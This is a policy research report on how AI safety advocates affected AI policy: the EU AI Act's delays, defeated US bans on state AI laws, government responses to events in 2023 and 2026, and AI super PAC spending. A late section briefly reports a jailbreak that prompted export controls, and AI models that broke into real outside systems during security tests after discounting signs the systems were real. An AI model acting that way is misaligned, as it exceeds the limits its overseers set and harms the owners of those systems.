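That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to simplify the Act (Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the proposals to lobbying by large technology companies. Negotiators agreed to delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028 (PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*).

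The delay does not apply to the chapter on general-purpose models, but the omnibus reopened the question of who supervises some of the products built on them. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing how to divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities when one company makes both the model and the product. Enforcement may be the weaker point. *EU AI Act*, an assessment by the think tank CFG, warns that a severe lack of enforcement capacity could turn the law into a "paper tiger".

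Safety advocates may have been lucky to lose an early argument about general-purpose AI. FLI wanted these systems to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, and the Parliament's lead negotiators briefly wanted to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. If either had succeeded, the 2026 delay to the high-risk rules would probably have postponed the rules for general-purpose AI too.

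## Did safety advocates help to defeat federal bans on state AI laws?

Safety advocates probably helped to defeat the first attempt, a moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate dropped in July 2025. They supplied legal analysis and some of the coordination, but the decisive votes and much of the pressure came from conservative Republicans. There is less evidence that safety advocates affected later attempts. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, though it will probably take up the question again in 2027.

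A blocked bill leaves no final text to search for an advocate's wording, so an investigator has to study the decisions that stopped it and ask who changed sides, when, and what they had heard by then. The usual failure rate of bills is also a poor guide, because this proposal had the support of House and Senate leaders and the White House and seemed on its way to passing, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

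### The moratorium of 2025

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, though few people had noticed it. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the moratorium was in it.

The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority, but only if every provision concerned the budget, as the Byrd Rule requires. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants, so that states that regulated AI would risk losing money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, accepted this version on 22 June (Mintz (2025)). But Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the link to grants gave opponents a new argument, that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme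 and not just of $500 million in new AI money.

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican opponent. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on Tuesday.

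### The coalition against it

Much of the opposition's influence came from Republican officials. Josh Hawley was one of the first senators to object, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled. Hawley and Blackburn had come out against the moratorium by 26 June, before more Republican governors and state senators spoke up over the last weekend. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors signed a letter against it. A group of 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed another letter, which Encode publicised. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

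The activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon urged conservatives to call their senators. Davis also said he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

Other groups joined the opposition for their own reasons. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, many focused on children or consumers, attacked the Blackburn–Cruz deal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, called the deal "dangerously worse" than the original because it could block even long-standing common-law claims against AI companies. Artists seem to have had influence mainly through Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against using AI to copy performers' voices.

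The safety advocates in the coalition included Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that advises legislators. Their main concern was catastrophic risk. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a commentary by a writer who worries about human extinction from AI, says that hardly anyone mentioned this risk publicly. Key Republicans talked about children, copyright, privacy and the power of large technology companies.

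### Would it have failed without them?

The safety groups' best claim to influence rests on the day Blackburn changed her mind. At 9:55 on Sunday evening, two LawAI researchers published an analysis of the deal, warning that the new text seemed not to protect the laws its drafters meant to exempt (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night.

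The timing and Blackburn's motive both fit the claim. She cared most about Tennessee's AI laws and children's online safety (Axios, *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025), and according to the analysis she received, the deal would endanger both. But Bannon and Davis were reportedly calling her office on the same day. When Politico asked why the deal had collapsed, she did not explain (StateScoop). Her public statement mentioned parents and Tennessee's creative community, but she might have mentioned them no matter who had persuaded her.

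Other groups could also have supplied the legal argument. The privacy group EPIC (2025) raised the same problem on Monday. So did Public Citizen, and the Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) objected to the burden clause too. Some of them may have read LawAI's analysis first, but the clause was in plain view and all three organisations were already following the bill. LawAI may have saved them a few hours, which could have mattered in a fight that lasted little more than a day. (Not everyone accepted the argument. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the exemptions.)

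LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) claims that in June the organisation became the "go-to advisor" on broadband funding, Senate procedure and the risk of lawsuits against states. It briefed congressional staff, and other groups circulated its memos. LawAI had argued that the moratorium raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, but the parliamentarian allowed it.

Coordination is harder to check. Encode states on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition. Transformer supports part of this claim. It credits the coalition-building of Encode, ARI and LawAI, and suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without it. AP's account names no AI safety group, but this is only weak evidence against Encode's claim, because AP was writing about a split among conservatives and mostly quoted conservatives. Still, Bannon and the governors would have joined the fight without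 Encode.

The coalition probably did not lack money. Donors that fund work on catastrophic risk, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for some of the organising through their donations to Encode, but a governor's letter or a call from Bannon costs almost nothing.

Any estimate of the safety groups' influence depends heavily on what Blackburn would have done without them. Suppose there was a 25% chance that she would have kept to the deal, and a 60% chance that the moratorium would then have survived. The groups' work that weekend would have raised the chance of defeating it by 15 percentage points (0.25 × 0.6). Someone who thinks Bannon and Davis would almost certainly have changed her mind anyway might replace the 25% with 5%, which gives three points. Someone who thinks the loophole argument was decisive, and that nobody else would have made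 it to her in time, might use 60%, which gives 36 points. All these inputs are guesses, but an estimate of either zero or 100 points would be hard to defend.

Transformer describes the result as a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety, and says a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports this view. She accepted the deal when she believed it protected children and artists, even though it would still have stopped states from enforcing laws on catastrophic risk.

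### Why 99 to 1 says little

The final vote understates support for the moratorium because it took place after the outcome was settled. Neil Chilson, a supporter of the moratorium whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Republican leaders planned a unanimous vote to reunite their senators after Blackburn's reversal. Thom Tillis prevented unanimity by voting no. Chilson calls the result "a really close win" for the opponents. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* also describes the vote as an agreement to drop the issue.

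Both had reason to play down a defeat, but the facts support them. Cruz voted to remove his own provision and acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

The count was also so close that a real contest could have gone either way by a vote or two. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Blackburn made four. But one reporter counted only three likely Republican opponents even after Blackburn left the deal, while Davis insisted there were more.

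Republican leaders also had to protect the larger bill, which passed the Senate by only 51 to 50. One more Republican defection would have defeated it. Even if Cruz could have won a vote on the moratorium, keeping it might have caused the whole bill to fail.

### The attempts that followed

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. On 19 November, the Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) announced that the coalition that had opposed preemption that summer was already fighting back.

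Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill in early December. This defeat is weaker evidence of the safety groups' influence than the July one, because the bill needed some Democratic votes in the Senate and Senator Ed Markey was urging Democrats to oppose it if it contained preemption (Office of Senator Ed Markey). Some of the campaigning also came too late to matter, such as a letter to Congress that whistleblower organisations dated 2 December, the day Scalise conceded (Transparency International U.S. (2025)). ARI's own statement, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* (MacKenzie), credits a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers.

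The victory in Congress led President Trump to sign an executive order on 11 December. Republicans had earlier persuaded him to hold back a draft order while they looked for a bill to which they could attach preemption, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The signed order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

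An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026 that requires outside audits. But federal pressure may have worked in some states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of laws like Colorado's original one. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

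The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill taken from the draft, the FRONTIER Act.

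The table shows how the proposals in Congress have changed.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year pause | None | Removed in July 2025 |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Five-year pause with exemptions | None | Collapsed in about a day |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Preemption | No meaningful standard | Dropped in December 2025 |
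| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year pause for laws on AI development | Audits of frontier developers twice a year | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | National rules on the same subjects | Not passed, and under revision |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only less protective laws give way | National minimum standards | Proposed |

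ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and other safety groups gathered more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters asking Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws (Encode). She cosponsored the FRONTIER Act anyway, but her November outline would let stricter state laws stand. The petition may have contributed to that change, but Democrats had also just won control of the next House, which gave her less need to compromise. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the new Congress starts in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

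### What a repeated defence is worth

Unlike a state law, which stays in force until someone repeals it, a defeated ban can return within months. The July 2025 victory therefore gave states more time to regulate. If it prevented a five-year moratorium, and a similar ban has a 30% chance of passing at the end of each year, states can expect about 2.8 years of freedom to regulate out of the five (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24). They can expect 4.1 years if the annual chance is 10%, and 1.9 years if it is 50%.

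Advocates can easily count the same years twice. A group that claimed five years of protection for the July victory and another five for the December one would claim nearly twice the time at stake. More accurately, the July victory secured the five months until the defence bill, and protection after that depended on winning again.

It is also unclear what states would have lost. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws after July 2025, and a moratorium might have prevented both. But Cruz's version relied on threatening states' grants, so a rich state might have given up the money and regulated anyway. The moratorium would also have applied to existing laws, so a similar ban passed later could stop states from enforcing laws they enacted in the meantime.

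Delaying preemption can also improve its terms. After the attempt to pass it in the defence bill failed, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted that the industry would have to concede far more next time, and the 2026 bills do offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. The earlier defeats may have caused some of that change, in which case they did more than delay preemption, but AI's growing unpopularity could also explain it.

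The FRONTIER Act might split the coalition. It would leave states free to protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general consumer law, which covers much of what the safety groups' allies wanted in 2025. It would mainly preempt state laws on the subjects that safety advocates care about most. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said after the moratorium's defeat that it was easier for opponents to agree on what they opposed than on what they wanted.

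Safety advocates may not want to block every federal bill that would preempt state AI laws. LawAI's Charlie Bullock has argued for preempting narrow categories of state law in exchange for substantive federal rules. A national audit requirement could reduce risk more than the California and New York laws do, since neither requires audits. If so, defeating the bill that contained it would be a loss, even though advocates could count it as a success.

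## Did policy move because of advocates or because of events?

Events mostly determined when governments acted on AI, and advocates had some influence on what they did. Legislators took up the subject in 2023 mainly because of the release of ChatGPT, but safety advocates probably helped turn Britain's response towards extreme risks. In 2026 the White House acted because of a model with unusual hacking abilities, and security officials shaped most of the response.

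A donor's view of this question affects when it makes sense to give. Money spent on advocacy between crises is wasted if events alone determine policy, but if governments in a hurry adopt proposals that already exist, the quiet years are a good time to pay people to write them.

### How proposals meet events

The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the agenda, the problems officials are paying attention to, from the alternatives, the solutions they are considering. Each can develop for years without the other. Policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, which Kingdon called a window. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells one of his examples, the creation of health maintenance organisations in the early 1970s. Congress had argued about health care for years, and no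 proposal seemed to fit until the head of one policy group proposed private, competing insurers.

A focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that pushes an issue up the agenda, can open a window for policy change. Thomas Birkland's research on American disasters suggests that what follows depends partly on who is already organised. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for better earthquake preparation, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress gave less attention to limiting hurricane damage.

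On this account, advocates and events can both be necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. Suppose a safety law has a 2% chance of passing in a year with no shock and no prepared proposal, 4% with only the proposal, 20% with only the shock, and 40% with both. In a year with both, removing the shock would lower the chance by 36 percentage points, and removing the proposal would lower it by 20. Those reductions add up to 56 points, but the shock and the proposal together raised the chance by only 38. Someone who credits the shock and someone who credits the advocates can therefore both correctly claim more than half of the gain.

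Advocates have to start work before they know whether a shock is coming. If the chance of a shock is one in four, the proposal is worth 6.5 points on average (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2), and 5 of those points come from the years with a shock.

### What got legislators' attention in 2023

The events of 2023 came so close together that their order matters.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
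| February 2023 | *The New York Times* prints a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| April | Ian Hogarth warns of "God-like" AI in the *Financial Times*, and the UK announces an AI taskforce |
| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies to the US Senate |
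| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| June | The UK announces a summit on AI safety and picks Hogarth to lead its taskforce |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | The UK hosts the summit at Bletchley Park |

Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) from Stanford HAI, a research institute. State legislators proposed 150, up from 61. Mentions of AI in the proceedings of 80 national legislatures rose from 1,247 to 2,175. Stanford HAI links the increases to ChatGPT, but yearly totals can't separate its effect from that of the pause letter and the extinction statement, which were both published in 2023. The totals also depend on how researchers count. A later edition, Stanford HAI's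 *Policy and Governance*, covers 75 countries and gives 1,557 mentions for 2023, 28% fewer.

Better evidence comes from people who saw attitudes in Congress change. Dragos Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on AI, contacted members of Congress in 2020 and found little interest. When he visited in 2023, he found "a different mood". Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* attributes the change to ChatGPT. A former congressional staff member, writing for IDDP (2024), a research institute at George Washington University, recalls that the Bing story in February 2023 caught lawmakers' attention in a way that earlier technology journalism had not. ChatGPT's release and the Bing story both came before the pause letter.

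The extinction statement came too late to have started the rush of hearings and briefings. Altman's hearing took place two weeks before the statement, and eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed that hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. The statement may have done more to interest legislators in extreme risks than in AI generally. In late July, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from three witnesses who had all signed the statement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

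Attention to AI led to few new laws. Only one of the 181 federal AI bills passed in 2023, and the number of AI-related laws passed across 128 countries fell from 39 to 28. Safety advocates were also just one of several groups with proposals ready when Congress turned to AI, and many of the ideas it considered came from people with concerns other than safety. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* counts six proposals to require labels or other disclosures on AI-generated content. A House member had already included that idea in a 2019 bill on deepfakes.

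In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that senators took up the industry's descriptions of AI as enormously beneficial, impossible to stop and tied to American values. At the July hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Bengio and Russell, who were both present, had signed the letter that asked for one.

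Leach documents what senators believed better than where those beliefs came from. The paper pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. Leach also counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but reports elsewhere that 21 people testified, and classes Bengio as partly industry.

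Senators were more open to licensing than to a pause. That autumn Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new agency that would license powerful AI systems, according to R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023). Congress did not enact the proposal. Some safety advocates wanted licensing, but Altman had also suggested it in May, so we can't tell from the proposal whom the senators were listening to.

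### Why Britain held a safety summit

The case for advocates' influence is stronger in Britain, but it rests on a change in the taskforce's purpose rather than on the decision to fund it. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement and less than two weeks after Hogarth's article. Budget decisions usually take longer than that. According to the announcement's title, which the AI Now Institute cites, the taskforce was to help the UK "Build and Adopt Next Generation of Safe AI". That aim is closer to industrial policy than to preventing catastrophe.

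By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests whether new models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or escape their developers' control. Hogarth's appointment is the clearest link between this change and the public warnings. He had argued in his article that the race between AI companies could end in "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (TIME's *Ian Hogarth*), and two months later the government put him in charge of the taskforce. When he took the job, he talked of a plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety" (UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). But Hogarth had also invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written a well-known annual report on the industry, so officials might have considered him even without the article.

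The statement's role in this is harder to establish. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that at a meeting in May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME cites two people with knowledge of the meeting. But the UK Government (2023) published its account of the meeting on 24 May, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days later. Sunak may have heard about the statement early, since people were signing it before publication, or TIME's sources may have merged two memories.

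The official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the subjects discussed, so Sunak had heard the idea before the statement was published. TIME reports that he invited the three executives to the summit at that meeting. If so, planning was under way before the public saw the statement, and the statement mainly helped him justify the summit. He used it that way in June, when he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also connects the summit's announcement to the alarm the statement caused.

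Every government saw ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement at about the same time, but only Britain responded by calling a world summit on extreme risks. The EU added the new models to a law it had been drafting since before ChatGPT. China's rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release for it to have prompted them. The difference must come from something local, such as Sunak's own interest, Google DeepMind's presence in London or the advocates near his government.

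*Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes a Politico article which reported that effective altruists, many of whom worry about human extinction, were shaping Sunak's plans. But others were pushing in a similar direction. The Tony Blair Institute, which is not a safety group, recommended in *A New National Purpose* that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), writing for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a safety group, set out a plan for managing AI risks. It came out in August, after the government had announced the summit, so it could have affected only the agenda and what followed.

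The summit's agenda did change that summer, but away from the advocates' main concern. An observer quoted by PoliticsHome said the government's early proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". After officials received feedback, the agenda widened to include subjects such as misinformation.

### Where the Biden order came from

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered subjects from civil rights to AI in schools. The part that safety advocates cared about most required developers of the most powerful models to test them and share the results with the government. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Public excitement about ChatGPT explains why Biden wanted an order that year, but not why officials wrote a rule for models that did not exist yet.

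That rule had several possible sources. In July, seven companies had promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before launch and share information about risks. The idea of tracking the computing power used in training goes back at least to 2021, when Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues suggested a version of it to the European Commission. Whittlestone was also one of the researchers behind the British plan of August 2023. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received funding for AI work from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), helped to draft the order's reporting rules. RAND has also advised the US military since the 1940s, so its involvement is evidence that both advocates and security experts had influence.

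President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up at the same time as Britain's, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued to test companies' models before release.

### The shock of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the executive order that followed to Mythos. This is good evidence that events moved policy, because the same administration had spent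 the previous year trying to remove AI rules, and years of advocacy had not changed its position.

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating a draft executive order under which companies could give the government access to their strongest models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First that urged him to test and approve powerful models. The letter came in the week Trump was due to sign the order, too late to have prompted the draft.

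On 21 May Trump postponed the signing after a call from David Sacks, who had been his AI adviser until March. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Twelve days later Trump signed the order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change shortened a 90-day period to 30 days.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, called the order a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called it a "minor win for the tech industry". They were using different baselines, since the industry did well compared with the 90-day draft, while the order's supporters did well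 compared with having no order, which had looked likely for most of those 12 days. Neither comparison isolates the effect of advocates outside government, and the public record does not show why Trump changed his mind.

The order's content is better evidence of who shaped it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes a model's skill at hacking the only danger that triggers the review. The review does not cover biological weapons or loss of human control, which safety advocates had worried about for years. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's existing testing centre, is only consulted on the system's design.

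Security officials therefore seem to have chosen the order's scope, but early government access to models predates the order. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI, and CSIS regards the order as largely an extension of that practice to more agencies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with the mandatory testing in Biden's order. Advocates and researchers had helped make pre-release testing a normal government practice, and officials who wanted to act quickly in 2026 could build on it.

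### Export controls and the break-ins

Advocates had much less to do with the government's next step. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not a formal test. Officials used a law written for other purposes, and the ban bears little resemblance to the safety plans, audits and incident reports that advocates had been drafting since 2023.

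Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. An openly mandatory system would need a statutory basis, according to Just Security, and Congress had not provided one. Some safety advocates had wanted licensing, but few would have kept the criteria secret.

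The events closest to what safety advocates had predicted came later in the summer. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. None of this can explain the June decisions, which came first.

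So far the federal response to the break-ins has also relied on existing powers. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, among other things. The commission used its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports.

| Government response | Event before it | Likely source of the main idea |
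|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce's turn to safety, 2023 | ChatGPT | Safety advocates and researchers, among others |
| Biden order's reporting rule, 2023 | ChatGPT | Safety researchers, companies and RAND |
| Trump order on early access, June 2026 | Mythos | Testing practice since 2023, narrowed to hacking by security officials |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Reported jailbreak | Officials using an existing law |
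| Trade commission's subpoenas, 2026 | Safety incidents, among other concerns | Officials using an existing law |

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Weekly counts of new hearings, bills and news stories would be more useful than yearly ones, because the pause letter came only sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the extinction statement almost ten weeks after that. A researcher could compare the periods between these events, counting items about extreme risks separately from those about AI in general. If ChatGPT alone drove the increase, stories and hearings about extreme risks should have risen along with the rest before March. If the letter and the statement mattered, the share about extreme risks should have jumped after each one. Even then, the effect of the pause letter would be hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which was released a week earlier.

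The same counts would be worth making in several countries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media after ChatGPT, classifies articles by whether they emphasise short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. Using that method to compare countries with many safety groups to countries with few would show whether the groups changed the debate or ChatGPT's release raised the same worries everywhere. The sample would be small, and advocates may choose to work in countries whose governments are already interested.

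For any single policy, the best evidence is a dated proposal specific enough to recognise later. Advocates could publish a list now of exactly what they would want a government to do after the next serious incident, and evaluators could ask security officials and companies for similar lists. If a government then adopted a rule that appeared on only one list, evaluators could trace the rule's origin much more easily.

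## Did election spending on AI change results or lawmakers' behaviour?

AI super PACs probably changed few, if any, results in the 2026 US elections. Their money is most likely to have mattered in one Democratic primary in New York, and even there it is unclear which side it helped. The effect on sitting lawmakers could be larger, because a lawmaker who sees a colleague attacked may quietly drop a bill. There is little evidence for that effect, though, and by November the threat looked weaker than it had in the spring.

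### Who spent what

Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules that would override state laws. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. It spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million.

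Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). But a gift that covers a non-profit's other costs frees other donors' money for elections. Six Anthropic employees also gave the super PACs $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker.

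Both networks announced much larger sums than their super PACs' filings show. Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in hand (NOTUS). Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the lead committee started the year with $39.3 million. By April the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts only $80.8 million for the network's super PACs by late November, of which they spent $37.3 million on 50 races. Some of the other $60 million probably went to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors. Some may have been pledges, since Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

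Public First Action, a non-profit, said in June that it had raised $80 million. Its super PACs spent about $26 million on candidates. The Democratic arm spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the Republican arm spent $7.4 million, according to Citation Needed. Most of the Democratic arm's money came from the non-profit, so the public cannot see who the original donors were. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this and points out that Leading the Future's super PAC names its main donors.

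Another safety group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million by October across its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Democratic organisers founded it with backing from tech workers. The Axios article *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put total spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. The safety side therefore spent more on elections than Leading the Future did, although it was outspent on lobbying.

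### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on New York's 12th congressional district than on any other contest. Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, was one of many Democrats running for the open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, when he was far behind the leading candidates, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

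Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Citation Needed records $13.2 million from Public First in his favour, while Transformer records $15 million. The higher figure is probably more complete, because it comes from a later count and matches Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks seems to use the lower figure. Spending by other safety super PACs brought the total in Bores's favour to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

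Bores came second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

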